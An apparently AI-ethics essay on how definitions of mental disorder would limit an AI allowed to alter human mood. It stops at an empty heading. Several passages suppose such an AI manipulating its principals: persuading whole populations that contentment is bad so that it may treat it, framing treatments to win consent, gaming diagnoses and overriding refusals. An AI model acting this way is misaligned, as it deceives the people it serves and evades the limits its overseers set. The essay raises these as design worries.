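In Eldar and Niv's version of the mathematical model, a reward feels γᵐ times as large as it is, where m is mood and γ measures how strongly mood colours perception. Suppose γ is 2 and an AI holds m at 0.9 by direct stimulation. A daily reward of 1 then feels like 1.87, and the person's expectations settle at 1.87. Their mood stays at 0.9 whether life goes well or badly, so it carries no information. If the stimulation ends, the same daily reward falls 0.87 short of what they expect, and an unchanged life disappoints them until their expectations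 come down. On Nesse's theory, they would also have kept pursuing hopeless goals during the stimulation, because nothing would have discouraged them.

But an AI could also produce bliss by giving the brain false rewards and letting the mood system respond. A constant false reward wouldn't work, since its effect would fade as the real one did in the thirty-day example. To keep the daily surprise at 1, the AI would have to increase the false reward by 0.2 every day without end. The person's mood would then stay high, but the mood system would be working as selection shaped it to, because it would be responding correctly to false information.

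Lilienfeld and Marino (1999), in *Essentialism Revisited*, apply this reasoning to panic disorder. If someone panics because they believe their racing heart means an imminent heart attack, their alarm system is responding as it should to a signal of mortal danger. One of Wakefield's own thought experiments supports the same conclusion. In it, chronic stomach pain doesn't count as a disorder if a tight belt causes it. An electrode, like the belt, is an outside cause.

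A defender of the argument can reply that poison also comes from outside, and that both Boorse and Wakefield count poisoning as a disorder. On Wakefield's 2014 wording, the test is whether a part can still perform its function. A tight belt leaves the nerves that signal pain working, but a current that holds mood at one level makes the mood system unable to register a loss, at least until somebody turns the current off. So the argument seems sound for bliss that an AI imposes directly. For bliss that comes from false rewards, the defender would have to find a fault at an earlier stage, in the part of the brain that registers rewards that don't exist, and a part that responds to false signals isn't obviously faulty.

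A harder case is the one that fell outside Boorse's definition, in which an AI could shift a person's mood upwards while leaving all its rises and falls intact. That mood would still track events, though perhaps less usefully. In the model with γ at 2, adding 0.5 to mood makes every reward feel 41 per cent larger. If people give up hopeless goals only when their mood falls below a certain level, raising their mood would also make them give up later. Nobody knows how large a shift would do real damage, so the argument rules out flat bliss but doesn't establish exactly how far an AI may raise someone's mood.

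Even if bliss is a dysfunction, Wakefield wouldn't call it a disorder unless it also did harm. Suppose an AI kept a blissful person fed and safe, and their society came to regard the state as enviable. The person would then belong in the second row of the table, and an AI would have no disorder to treat. The restoration rule would still forbid an AI to put anyone into that state, because the rule sets normal function as the end point of treatment. The upper limit therefore depends on the biological half of Wakefield's analysis, which is the half critics have concentrated on.

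### Problems with an evolutionary standard

Nesse asked three leading neuroscientists why people have the capacity for depression. One said that groups with a mixture of optimists and pessimists do better. Another said that negative mood is simply harmful, and the third blamed abnormalities in the brain's chemical signalling. Nesse thinks all three are mistaken, but specialists in the evolution of mood have also made competing proposals. His earlier article *Is depression an adaptation?* (2000) lists some of them: low mood might signal a need for help, signal submission after a conflict over status, detach people from unreachable goals, or regulate how they invest their effort.

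These proposals can lead to opposite conclusions about the same patient. For example, a man who tried for years to win back his former wife has now given up, but his mood is still low. If the function of low mood is to make people abandon hopeless goals, it has already served that function, and its persistence suggests a dysfunction. If its function is to attract help, and nobody has helped him, it may be working as it should. The restoration rule requires the AI to treat him in the first case and leave him alone in the second.

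Wakefield's analogy with water partly answers this worry. People understood what water was long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. He uses the analogy to show that "disorder" is an everyday idea rather than a technical one, but it also explains how doctors can be confident that something has gone wrong in a patient without knowing the mechanism. That confidence is reasonable for the woman whose despair no longer responds to anything. It doesn't help much with the divorced man, whose case depends on which function low mood has.

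Some abilities may have no evolved function. Lilienfeld and Marino's main examples in 1995 were music and arithmetic, which they regard as by-products of abilities that selection did favour. (Biologists use the term "exaptation" for a feature that has taken on a use it didn't evolve for.) Neurologists nevertheless recognise disorders, amusia and acalculia, in which people lose or lack these abilities. If the brain didn't evolve to do arithmetic, then being unable to do it isn't the failure of an evolved function.

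Lilienfeld and Marino (1999) quote Wakefield's reply that a dysfunction can cause harm indirectly. When all the parts of a brain work as natural selection shaped them to, the brain can learn arithmetic as a side effect. If a person can't learn it despite good teaching and real effort, some underlying part has probably failed. Lilienfeld and Marino object that the same reasoning produces absurd diagnoses. Someone who loses the use of their arms can't cook or drive, so they would have "cooking disorder" and "driving disorder".

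This objection seems to be about names. A person whose arms don't work has a disorder, even if "cooking disorder" is a poor name for it. An AI under the restoration rule needs to know whether a part has failed and which one to repair, and Wakefield's reply gives it a way to find out. The same reasoning would apply to a patient who no longer enjoys music, if the loss comes from a fault in a system that natural selection did shape, such as the one that produces pleasure.

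The objection from natural variation is harder to answer. Lilienfeld and Marino accept that there is a real boundary between what selection favoured and what it didn't when selection favours everyone on one side of a threshold, or both extremes over the middle. But selection often favours intermediate levels of a trait, with the disadvantage growing gradually towards the extremes, as it probably does for blood pressure and proneness to anxiety. In these cases no point separates function from dysfunction. Wakefield answers that a blurred boundary isn't a problem as long as there are clear cases on either side, and that doctors diagnose diabetes and high blood pressure without a precise line. Lilienfeld and Marino reply that he is confusing a blurred boundary with one that doesn't exist, since doctors can always agree on a cut-off even where there is no natural boundary.

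Lilienfeld and Marino are probably right that most, perhaps all, mood disorders lie on a continuum of this kind. They point out that selection rarely gives everyone the same set point. Some extreme temperaments may even persist because they benefit a small minority. If mood disorders do lie on a continuum, designers using Wakefield's analysis would have to choose a cut-off by convention, as they would with Boorse's.

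Natural selection also works slowly, so people live with minds adapted to surroundings that no longer exist. Lilienfeld and Marino give the example of people who faint at the sight of blood. Their heart rate and blood pressure drop sharply, which may have reduced bleeding before there were bandages. Short-sightedness is another example, since reading in childhood may prompt a healthy eye to grow too long. In such cases everything works as designed, but the result is still bad. Wakefield accepts that such cases occur but denies that they are disorders, because "that is how humans are designed". Lilienfeld and Marino answer that people do regard many such conditions as disorders.

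Mood could be mismatched to modern life in a similar way. A doctoral student may work on a thesis for five years with little sign of progress. If mood evolved to make people abandon efforts that bring nothing within weeks or months, the student will lose heart long before there is good reason to. Eldar and colleagues allow for something similar, since moods can respond to a run of luck as if it were a trend. On Wakefield's view, the student's low mood is normal function in conditions it did not evolve for, so an AI following the restoration rule would have to leave it alone even if it ruined the thesis.

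### The smoke-detector principle

Normal function can also hurt people when their surroundings haven't changed. Pain, fever, coughing and anxiety are mostly defences, and Nesse argues that healthy defences produce many false alarms. He calls this the smoke-detector principle, because people put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast to have one that never misses a fire. In his example, an animal that hears a twig snap uses a few calories if it runs, but staying could be fatal if the sound came from a lion.

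Suppose an animal loses 1 unit by running and 1,000 units by being caught by the lion. Running is then worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000. If the animal runs from sounds right at that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 runs will be false alarms, even though its alarm system is working perfectly.

If low mood and anxiety work like this, a large share of human misery is normal. Nesse also thinks that much of it is unnecessary. In the Scientific American interview *Susceptibility to Mental Illness May Have Helped Humans Adapt over the Millennia*, the interviewer asked him whether antidepressants could be disadvantageous if low mood is a normal way of coping. He answered that doctors should weigh the harms and benefits of blocking each defence, and that because of the smoke-detector principle they can usually block it safely. Doctors already do this with fever and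 coughs. Surgeons also prescribe painkillers after an operation without first having to find a dysfunction in the patient's nerves. An AI following the restoration rule with Wakefield's definition would have to refuse the equivalent help for anxiety or sadness whenever the system producing it was working properly.

But the principle doesn't justify blocking every alarm. In the example, an AI that suppressed all 1,000 alarms at the threshold would save the animal 1,000 units of running and lose it 1,000 units to the lion, leaving it no better off. If the AI suppressed alarms at louder sounds, where a lion is more likely, the animal would be worse off. Blocking alarms helps if the AI can tell which ones are false, or if the world has become safer than it was when the alarm evolved. If lions are now ten times rarer, suppressing 10,000 of those alarms saves 10,000 units and still loses only 1,000.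 Blocking alarms may also be worthwhile because suffering is bad for the person who feels it, which a calculation about survival and reproduction leaves out. Each of these is a reason to weigh the benefits and harms in the particular case, whether or not the patient has a disorder.

Lilienfeld and Marino extend the point about defences to clinical depression. People who are prone to negative emotions tend to see a minor setback as a catastrophe, and this tendency often precedes their first severe depression. Lilienfeld and Marino argue that when such a person breaks down after losing a job, their mood system may be responding as it should to what the person sees as a disaster. Wakefield replies that selection did not shape this response for harmless situations, so responding to one in this way is a dysfunction. He and Lilienfeld and Marino disagree about whether to judge the mood system by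 the actual situation or by the information that reaches it. If Lilienfeld and Marino are right, an AI that adopted Wakefield's definition would have to leave some severely depressed people untreated.

### How people judge disorder

Wakefield presents his analysis as an account of what people already mean by "disorder", so it can be tested against their ordinary judgements. Most of his evidence comes from thought experiments. In one, a person whose IQ suddenly drops from 120 to 90 seems to have a disorder, while a person whose IQ has always been 90 doesn't. Wakefield explains the difference by arguing that only the first person's brain has stopped working as designed.

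Lilienfeld and Marino offer a rival explanation based on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on concepts. They think people compare a patient with a mental prototype of a "diseased person", built up from everyone they have known or read about who needed treatment. The prototype includes a vague belief that something is wrong with the body or mind and needs fixing, and a sudden decline is one of the strongest signs of that. Like the concept of a lake, this concept has clear examples but no natural boundary. In 1999 they explained the results of all twelve of Wakefield's thought experiments this way. They also argue that their account better explains why people call flu and allergy disorders, even though they believe the symptoms are mostly working defences.

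Neither side surveyed anyone for these thought experiments, but Lilienfeld and Marino cite a 1979 survey by Campbell, Scadding and Roberts. The researchers read out a list of conditions, such as malaria and schizophrenia, to doctors, other academics and students, and asked which were diseases. The most consistent predictor of the answers was how important a doctor was in diagnosis and treatment. Wakefield cites research he published with Pottick and Kirk in 2002, and a 2006 follow-up, on whether people see delinquent behaviour as a sign of disorder. He reports that lay people's judgements were similar to those of professionals.

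That agreement is encouraging for designers who want consistent verdicts, but it doesn't show that people were judging by dysfunction. The two groups could also agree because they share a prototype of disorder. To tell which explanation is right, experimenters would have to describe cases with the same symptoms and apparent need for treatment, and vary only whether an evolved mechanism had failed.

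The 1979 result creates a problem for the restoration rule. If people call a condition a disease partly because doctors treat it, the rule becomes circular for an AI that learns the concept from human usage, because the AI may treat only disorders, but treating a condition helps make it count as one. If drugs for ordinary disappointment became routine, people might start to see disappointment as an illness, and the AI would then be allowed to treat it. The opposite may have happened with fever. Lilienfeld and Marino suggest that if people no longer regard fever as a disorder, it is probably because they no longer think it always needs treatment. An AI could avoid this drift by applying Wakefield's definition instead of following current usage, but it would then need biological knowledge that nobody yet has.

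### The dispute over harm

Boorse thinks Wakefield should drop the harm condition because a dysfunction is already a disorder. Wakefield argued in 2014 that this confuses a diseased part with a diseased person. A pathologist who examines tissue will call a damaged cell pathological, but wouldn't conclude that the person it came from is unhealthy. Wakefield supports this with cases in which he thinks a part fails but the person has no disorder. His examples include healthy carriers of an infection, people who are HIV-positive, people with harmless mutations, and people with situs inversus totalis, whose internal organs are a mirror image of the usual layout.

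In his 2024 reply, Boorse denies that medicine recognises any such distinction. If there is a disease in your lung, he says, you have a lung disease and aren't perfectly healthy. He gives the example of athlete's foot, which is usually a lifelong infection. About 10 per cent of people have it in their feet at any time, and many never notice. Dermatology textbooks use the same name for it with or without symptoms. Similarly, between 6 and 19 per cent of men have pus cells in their semen and no symptoms, and a doctor who finds the cause will still diagnose an inflamed prostate. As for Wakefield's cases, Boorse argues that mirror-image organs aren't a dysfunction, and that medicine does classify latent HIV infection and carrying typhoid as disorders.

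Boorse seems to have the stronger case on physical medicine, because his examples come from standard textbooks and Wakefield's description of his own cases is open to dispute. Psychiatry is less clear. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder, and Robert Spitzer defended the decision by arguing that homosexuality did no harm, whether or not it involved a dysfunction. Of the two analyses, only Wakefield's can accommodate that defence. Boorse points out that Wakefield's distinction between part and person doesn't help here, since sexual orientation belongs to the whole person if anything does. He adds that if Wakefield's analysis fits psychiatry but not the rest of medicine, this casts doubt on whether psychiatry is a medical specialty.

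An AI's designers can leave the meaning of "disease" to pathologists, but they have to decide what the AI should do about harmless dysfunctions. Boorse accepts that a single dead cell is a trivial piece of pathology and that "to the pathologist no one is normal". If the same is true of minds, everyone's mood system has some small fault, and a restoration rule based on his account, which has no harm condition, would allow an AI to adjust everyone. The man in the second row of the table, who can't feel low and is none the worse for it, could be given treatment that made him capable of misery. Requiring harm protects him, but it also means the AI can't act on biology alone and has to rely on somebody's view of which lives are going badly.

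## Disorder as a value judgement, and the proposal to judge by welfare instead

Wakefield's analysis requires an AI to know what mood evolved to do, which nobody yet knows. Some philosophers hold a value-laden account, on which calling a condition a disorder is partly or wholly a judgement that it is bad. An AI could then apply the restoration rule with much less knowledge of biology, but it would have to know which states of mind are bad and whose judgement counts.

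### What the main accounts would allow

The philosopher and psychiatrist Bill Fulford, writing in 1989, starts from the patient's experience instead of a failing part. He argues that people feel ill when they can't do something they ordinarily just do, although nothing is stopping them. A man who can't raise his arm is ill if nobody is holding it down. A woman too depressed to get out of bed or follow a conversation fits this description well. An AI using this account could help her until she was able to do ordinary things again, but would have no reason to treat someone who is unhappy and still does them all. The account is harder to apply to bliss produced by electrodes, because a person who has lost the desire to do anything isn't trying and failing to do something.

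Lennart Nordenfelt's 1987 account defines a person as healthy if they are able, in standard circumstances, to reach their vital goals, which are the ones they need to reach to be at least minimally happy over time. The same gloom may therefore be an illness in a teacher who can no longer face a class but not in a writer who works well in low spirits. The problem is that an AI could close the gap between the teacher's ability and her goals either by lifting her mood until she can teach or by altering her desires until she no longer needs to. Because vital goals depend on happiness rather than desires, she wouldn't count as healthy merely for lowering her ambitions, but she could if an AI changed what makes her happy.

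Rachel Cooper argued in a 2002 paper that a disease is a condition that is bad for the person who has it, that makes them unlucky, and that medicine could potentially treat. The last two criteria depend on what an AI can do. A sufficiently capable AI could treat almost any mood. And someone of average cheerfulness isn't unlucky now, but might be if the AI cured everyone gloomier and left them the least happy person around.

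Russell Powell and Eric Scarffe keep Wakefield's idea of dysfunction and revise only the value half of his account. On their definition, a disease has to involve a biological dysfunction that is, or would be, "properly disvalued", meaning there are good moral reasons for thinking it bad. *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?* (Wakefield and Conrad, 2019) replies that this misinterprets the harm condition. *Valuable Harmful Dysfunctions* (Ballesteros and Batalla, 2024) quotes Wakefield's fuller explanation. He thinks it would be "absurd" to let a society's current opinions settle what is harmful, and appeals instead to the values that remain after "a dialectic that goes deeper than immediate reactions or consensus". So neither side would let an AI settle the value question by opinion poll. Powell and Scarffe would have it look for moral reasons, and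 Wakefield for one culture's considered values, because he doubts that a search for values beyond any culture would get very far at present.

Wakefield adds that the harm must come directly from the dysfunction, so a condition that hurts people only because others are prejudiced against it isn't a disorder. He applies this to autism, where much of the harm depends on how other people behave. As Ballesteros and Batalla report, he asks whether society could reasonably be expected to adapt, and thinks that where it could easily do so, the fault may lie with society. He concludes that removing the social harm of autism altogether would demand too much. An AI could change that answer by making it much easier to adapt, for example by explaining in real time what other people mean. The condition might then stop being a disorder without any change in the person.

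### Jean Améry's refusal

Ballesteros and Batalla test Wakefield's analysis on the philosopher Jean Améry, who survived torture and Auschwitz. Psychiatrists usually diagnosed survivors with KZ-Syndrom, or concentration camp syndrome, whose symptoms included low and unstable mood, poor sleep, memory problems and irritability. Améry rejected this diagnosis in a 1966 essay. He agreed that something in him was disordered, since in his resentment he wanted the past undone, which is impossible. But Germany was growing rich and wanted to move on, and he held on to his resentment so that the crimes would become morally real to the people who had committed them. He wrote that human beings may disagree with "every natural occurrence, including the biological healing that time brings about".

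Améry plausibly met both of Wakefield's conditions. Wakefield and his co-author Allan Horwitz accept that a normal reaction to trauma can be long and very painful, but they expect a healthy person to adapt eventually. After more than twenty years, Améry still didn't trust other people to leave him unharmed, or to help him if someone else attacked. The harm is also plain, since he wrote of finding himself alone anew each day. Ballesteros and Batalla conclude that Améry had a mental disorder by Wakefield's analysis, and that this verdict is wrong because his condition had moral worth. They admit that nobody can establish whether he had a dysfunction, but their argument requires only that someone like him could have one.

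An AI using Wakefield's definition could have classed Améry's resentment as something to cure. The restoration rule wouldn't have obliged it to act, because the rule only limits what an AI may treat. Any sensible version would also require consent, which Améry would have refused. Ballesteros and Batalla consider this reply, that a person can have a disorder and be right to keep it, but reject it because they think the label itself prevents other people from recognising the moral claim. That seems a little strong, since they also note that diagnosis has helped to get victims' suffering acknowledged. In the 1960s some German psychiatrists still denied that extreme humiliation could do lasting damage.

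The disorder label is more dangerous when an AI acts on it. If the resentment is a symptom, the person's refusal to give it up may look like a symptom too, and the AI could disregard that refusal.

The AI should not have treated him against his will, whatever the correct diagnosis. He knew what treatment would take away and had thought about it for years. There was still a case for offering help. He killed himself in 1978, which Ballesteros and Batalla do not consider because, as far as they know, he never directly linked that decision to the camps. An AI could have asked whether he wanted to sleep better and made no attempt to change his resentment.

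Powell and Scarffe might reach the same verdict if Améry's reasons are good enough to show that his condition isn't properly disvalued. But they treat post-traumatic stress disorder as clearly a disease, because nightmares, numbness and an inability to sustain relationships are bad on any plausible view of a good life. Ballesteros and Batalla agree about most patients but want exceptions for people like Améry, whose life was most meaningful when he could keep his resentment. Their exception gives the right answer in his case, but an AI applying it would have to judge what makes each person's life meaningful, which the restoration rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

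### An AI that can change values

Améry also describes how quickly a society's view of a state of mind can change. Just after the war, people often talked about German collective guilt, and he felt that his resentment agreed with public opinion. Twenty years later, many people regarded the same resentment as unhealthy.

An AI in conversation with millions of people could produce a change like that much faster. If values determine what counts as a disorder, it would be changing the limit on what it may do. An AI with the goal of making people happier, but permission to treat only disorders, may not alter a contented woman's mood. It can still persuade her and everyone she knows that merely contented people are missing most of what life has to offer. If they come to see her contentment as both bad and unlucky, it meets Cooper's definition of disorder by their values, and the AI may now treat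 it. On Nordenfelt's account, the AI would have to go further and cause the illness it then treats, by making her unable to be even minimally happy with the life she has.

The damage is more limited if the definition also requires a dysfunction. However much people came to despise contentment, Powell and Scarffe wouldn't call it a disease unless it involved a dysfunction. But if Boorse is right that nobody is entirely free of pathology, an AI could convince people that each small fault they now ignore is intolerable. The harm condition would then no longer constrain the AI, leaving only the requirement of a biological dysfunction, which nobody can yet apply to mood with much confidence.

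The simplest repair is for designers to record what people consider bad before switching the AI on, and to allow no updates. The AI would then gain nothing by changing people's minds about what is bad. But the record would also preserve the mistakes of its time. An AI given American psychiatry's values from 1970 would still class homosexuality as a disorder. The choice of date can matter a great deal even within one lifetime. Améry, for example, would have fared better under the values of 1946 than under those of 1966.

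A more flexible reply is to ask what the person would endorse on reflection, which is in the spirit of Wakefield's "dialectic" and Powell and Scarffe's "properly". If the AI has used bad arguments to turn someone against contentment, the person should reject the new opinion after careful thought, so it doesn't count. But someone has to work out what the person would conclude, and if the AI does this, it is predicting the result of a process it can influence.

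Mood also affects what people conclude on reflection. A severely depressed woman may reflect at length and conclude that she deserves no help, while someone in induced bliss would probably approve of it. Améry seems to have been aware of the problem. He asked how much longer he could believe in his resentments, and he saw the need to ask as proof of the power of natural healing. If an AI had healed him, he might well have thanked it afterwards, but his thanks wouldn't have shown that he was wrong before.

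The best version probably combines the two replies. The AI would go by what people valued before it had influenced them, and ignore approval that appears only after treatment. People whose views it hadn't shaped could correct the record when it was mistaken. This should stop an AI from moving its limit on purpose. But it would be hard to maintain for long if the AI talks to nearly everyone, because after a few years there might be few people left whose views it hadn't shaped.

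### Three standards for paying for care

Health insurers already have to decide which kinds of unhappiness they will pay to relieve. Sabin and Daniels (1994), in *Determining “Medical Necessity” in Mental Health Practice*, asked whether insurance should cover only the disorders in the DSM or also ordinary shyness and unhappiness. They compared three standards:

- Normal function: insurance pays to treat disorders and bring patients back to normal functioning.
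- Capability: insurance pays to help people who lack some important personal ability, such as confidence in company, whether or not a disorder explains the lack.
- Welfare: insurance pays to relieve unhappiness that people did not choose and can't easily overcome by themselves.

The three standards would cover different patients. The shy patient with bipolar disorder has a diagnosis, so the normal-function standard covers his treatment. The unhappy husband has no diagnosis, so only the welfare standard would cover him, unless some missing ability explains his misery. In *Medical Necessity and Psychotherapy*, the psychiatrist Chodoff retells the case of an unmarried woman of about thirty-five who had friends and was doing well at work, but felt empty and lost because, despite many attempts, she had never managed to form a lasting relationship with a man. Chodoff thinks therapy had a good chance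 of helping her, but he asks whether she was "sick" and what the diagnosis would be. The normal-function standard would not cover her. The capability standard would if sustaining a relationship counts as one of the important abilities, and the welfare standard would without much argument.

Sabin and Daniels prefer to judge by normal function, partly because of cost. In the summary to a 1996 reprint, Daniels and Sabin describe insurers' fear that mental health care would be a "bottomless pit". That concern matters less for an AI that can treat one more person for almost nothing. But Daniels and Sabin also ask when people should be responsible for correcting their own deficits of happiness, and that question remains even when treatment is cheap. The woman in Chodoff's example, for instance, might prefer to work out for herself why her relationships end.

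Chodoff thinks the normal-function standard also leads to dishonest diagnoses. Therapists who want to help patients who don't fit a diagnosis have to "fudge diagnoses" so that insurers will pay. An AI with the goal of making people happy and a rule against treating the healthy would have the same incentive, on a far larger scale. Chodoff proposes replacing "medical necessity" with "health necessity", under which clinicians would openly justify a service by its benefits, drawbacks and costs, even for people who are in considerable distress but don't fit a diagnosis.

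### Welfarist psychiatry

Others want to drop disease from the decision. Savulescu and Roache, in *Psychological disadvantage and a welfarist approach to psychiatry*, argue that medicine should concentrate on traits that reduce well-being, whether or not they are symptoms of a disease. McConnell and Savulescu (2020), in *Welfarist Psychiatry Goes Global*, define a psychological disadvantage as a stable trait that tends to make someone's life go worse in their circumstances. Strong social anxiety is a serious disadvantage for a politician but hardly one for a forest worker who can avoid company. Everyone has some disadvantages, and they come in degrees, so there is no threshold between illness and health or between treatment and enhancement. On this view, relieving severe depression and helping a nervous speaker relax are the same kind of work, and the depressed patient comes first because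 the disadvantage is greater.

An AI following this proposal wouldn't need a diagnosis before acting, but it would still need a stopping point. McConnell and Savulescu would adjust a trait only until further adjustment no longer improved the person's well-being. They reject the view that well-being is only pleasure, which would make permanent bliss the stopping point. They do so partly because people adapt to most things. People who become paraplegic say after a time that they are about as happy as before, yet few would excuse a surgeon who declined to reverse the paralysis because the patient would get used to it. So McConnell and Savulescu also count objective goods, which might include relationships and personal development. Bliss could then be a loss overall if it made someone lose their friends.

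But McConnell and Savulescu leave open which theory of well-being is right and what to do when happiness conflicts with the other goods. A psychiatrist can discuss these questions with the patient, but an AI that acts on its own needs answers to them, so its designers have to specify the richer goal after all.

The proposal has some odd results because well-being depends on surroundings. McConnell and Savulescu say that where people expect long mourning, a lack of depressive symptoms might itself be a disadvantage. An AI might then have a reason to make a cheerful widow sadder. It could also change the surroundings, which McConnell and Savulescu would often prefer, especially where prejudice causes the suffering.

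Consent is the main protection. McConnell and Savulescu would not force treatment on someone for their own good, and they accept that a person may reasonably keep a disadvantage in order to stand up for what is right, which fits Améry well. They would also grant a competent patient's legal request for treatment that might make them worse off, so an AI could wirehead a competent adult who asked, where the law allowed it. They make an exception for traits that seriously endanger other people, such as violent impulses, which doctors could treat without consent. This may be reasonable if courts supervise it, but an AI applying the exception would be altering people against their will based on its own estimate of how dangerous they are.

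The usual objection is that, without a definition of disorder to limit them, psychiatrists will find something to treat in everybody. McConnell and Savulescu reply that the main worry about overtreatment is that people receive treatments, especially drugs, that don't work, and that welfarists recommend only what they expect to improve well-being. This is a good answer to the worry about ineffective drugs, but a weaker one for an AI, because its treatments might work extremely well and the worry would be how many people it changed.

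### Whether normal mood has any authority

Opponents of welfarism need a reason to stop improving mood once it is normal. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* challenges the distinction between therapy and enhancement with the case of an 80-year-old who regains the stamina, eyesight and reaction time of his twenties. Calling this therapy seems as natural as calling it enhancement. The same could be said of a man of fifty who regains the high spirits he had at twenty.

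Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test, from 2006, challenges the preference for normal levels more generally. The test is to ask people who think increasing a trait would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are treating the present level as roughly the best one and ought to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they are merely attached to the status quo. For example, few people who object to making everybody slightly more cheerful would want everybody to be slightly gloomier.

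Selection tuned mood for survival and reproduction, and if Nesse is right about false alarms, it produces more misery than is good for the people who feel it. The risk of making any change is therefore a better reason to keep mood as it is than the claim that evolution has already tuned it. Bostrom and Ord have a second test for people who rely on that risk. Their example concerns intelligence, but the test also applies to mood. In the mood version, a pollutant will make everyone gloomier, so doctors give everyone a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the pollutant clears, and people's mood begins to rise above its old level. If the old level was best, doctors should now find a way to push mood back down, but most people would probably leave it alone.

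David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to raise mood and abolish suffering. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026), he says there is "no principled reason" to regard the existing range of mood as the only permissible one. He distinguishes his proposal from wireheading. He wants to change the genes that influence a person's baseline mood, so that ordinary life feels better while thought, motivation and relationships continue as before. As evidence that this is possible, he cites people whose mood is already at the top of the range and who think, work and love perfectly well.

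Those people are good evidence that someone can be very cheerful and live a full life, but not that anyone else made as cheerful would do the same, since whatever makes them cheerful may work only alongside the rest of their temperament. Pearce himself warns that a change that increased pleasure and removed desire would leave people content but with no motivation to do anything.

He also thinks people are not comparable to AI systems that score well on a reward signal without doing what their designers wanted, because nobody designed people to flourish and then used pleasure as a rough measure of it. Their pleasure is their own evaluation of how they are doing. But that evaluation can be wrong, since someone in flat bliss would keep judging their life good whatever happened in it. Pearce's higher baseline mostly avoids this objection because it would keep the rises and falls in mood.

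The most common defence of stopping at normal is caution. Glannon (2008) argues in *Psychopharmacological Enhancement* that a precautionary principle should limit the use of mood-enhancing drugs, because nobody knows their long-term effects. He would still let competent adults take them if they understood the risks, so his argument supports careful use and informed choice but gives little support to a ban.

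The reversal test is about which level of mood would be best overall. A defender of the restoration rule can concede that a higher level would be better and still not want an AI to choose it for everyone, particularly since, as Boorse points out, improvements beyond the norm go in different directions. On this defence, normal mood has no moral authority of its own and is merely a convenient place for an AI to stop when nobody has authorised it to go further. This seems to be the best case for the rule, but it makes the rule a default rather than a prohibition, because a person who wants more could authorise the AI to go further.

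### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that many people are wary of changing mood. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their own traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they thought fundamental to who they are. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the nineteen traits in order, from reflexes as the least fundamental to kindness as the most. Mood ranked fourth from the top and motivation fifth, so the two things the restoration rule is meant to protect are among the traits people least want a pill to improve. The concern participants cited most often was authenticity.

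These studies compared one trait with another and didn't test whether people would rather repair a low mood than raise a normal one. In 2015 Laura Cabrera, Nicholas Fitz and Peter Reiner asked people in the United States and Canada a question closer to that one. Respondents were more comfortable with a pill that brought someone up to the norm than with one that took them above it. This gives some support to the rule as a description of what people want, but it doesn't show where the norm is or whether their preference is a good one.

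Among Riis and colleagues' participants, those who found an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but their moral view didn't predict whether they would take it themselves. Participants' reluctance to change fundamental traits also depended on wording. When an advertisement presented the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, interest rose, and participants no longer preferred to leave fundamental traits alone. An AI that needs consent before it changes someone's mood would usually be the one describing the treatment, and it could truthfully describe many improvements as helping people to be themselves.

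## What changed between editions of the DSM, and how reliably the criteria are applied

Committees revise the DSM's diagnostic checklists from time to time, and clinicians who apply the same checklist to the same patient often disagree. Designers could still tell an AI to treat whatever the current edition lists, which would let them avoid choosing between the competing accounts of disorder. American clinicians and insurers already use the manual in much this way. The AI would then work from criteria such as five symptoms of depression lasting two weeks, instead of from a theory of what moods are for.

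### The manual's own definition

The 1952 and 1968 editions listed disorders without defining the term. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the six definitions that have appeared since.

Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III (1980), proposed defining mental disorders as a kind of medical disorder. He dropped the idea after the American Psychological Association objected that it might have reserved the treatment of mental disorders for physicians. The published version defines a mental disorder as a clinically significant behavioural or psychological pattern that typically comes with distress or disability, and adds, more cautiously, that "there is an inference" of some underlying dysfunction.

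Telles-Correia, Saraiva and Gonçalves (2018), in *Mental Disorder*, explain why DSM-III put harm first. Spitzer wanted a definition that clinicians with rival theories of the mind could share, and he thought that "dysfunction" itself needed defining. DSM-III therefore relies on the judgment that distress and disability are bad, which is a value judgment but one that nearly everyone shares.

The revised third edition, DSM-III-R (1987), made dysfunction a firm requirement, along with either present harm or a raised risk of it. It also introduced the exclusion of expectable responses, under which a condition is not a disorder if it is merely what one would expect after a particular event, such as the death of a loved one. This version is the closest to Wakefield's account. He developed his analysis in 1992 partly to repair it, because he thought it failed to separate disorder from normal suffering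 by not explaining what a dysfunction is. DSM-IV (1994) kept nearly the same wording.

DSM-5 (2013) defines a disorder as a clinically significant disturbance that "reflects a dysfunction" in the processes underlying mental functioning. Distress or disability only "usually" accompanies it. DSM-5-TR, the 2022 text revision, has the same definition. This is closer to Boorse's view that dysfunction is enough for a disorder. But the manual does not adopt his account of dysfunction or anyone else's, as *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* (2020) points out. Vacca and colleagues quote Troisi, who calls the definition tautological because a disorder reflects a dysfunction and the presence of a dysfunction defines a disorder.

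The exclusion of expectable responses changed too. In DSM-IV it covered responses that were both expectable and culturally sanctioned. DSM-5 requires only one of the two, but the response must be to a "common stressor or loss". An AI that took this wording literally would not apply the exclusion to Jean Améry's resentment at being tortured, however expectable it was, because torture is not a common stressor. An AI could also change which responses are expectable, as it could shift Boorse's cut-off. If it consoled almost everyone within days of losing a job, a month of despair would no longer be expectable.

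In practice, clinicians diagnose from the criteria for each disorder, not from the general definition. Zagaria and Zennaro (2023), in *A close look at sociality in DSM criteria*, examined 192 DSM-5 categories and found that 85 per cent mention clinically significant distress or impairment. So most diagnoses still require harm, even though the definition no longer does. Evidence of a dysfunction is much harder to find. Bergner and Bunford, two other critics whom Vacca and colleagues discuss, argue that a clinician who applied the definition strictly would have to establish a dysfunction as well as the listed symptoms, and could then diagnose hardly anyone.

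An AI faces the same choice. If it follows the definition strictly, it can treat almost nobody until psychiatry learns to detect dysfunctions, but if it follows only the lists, it can treat people the definition was meant to exclude.

### Two ways for a diagnosis to spread

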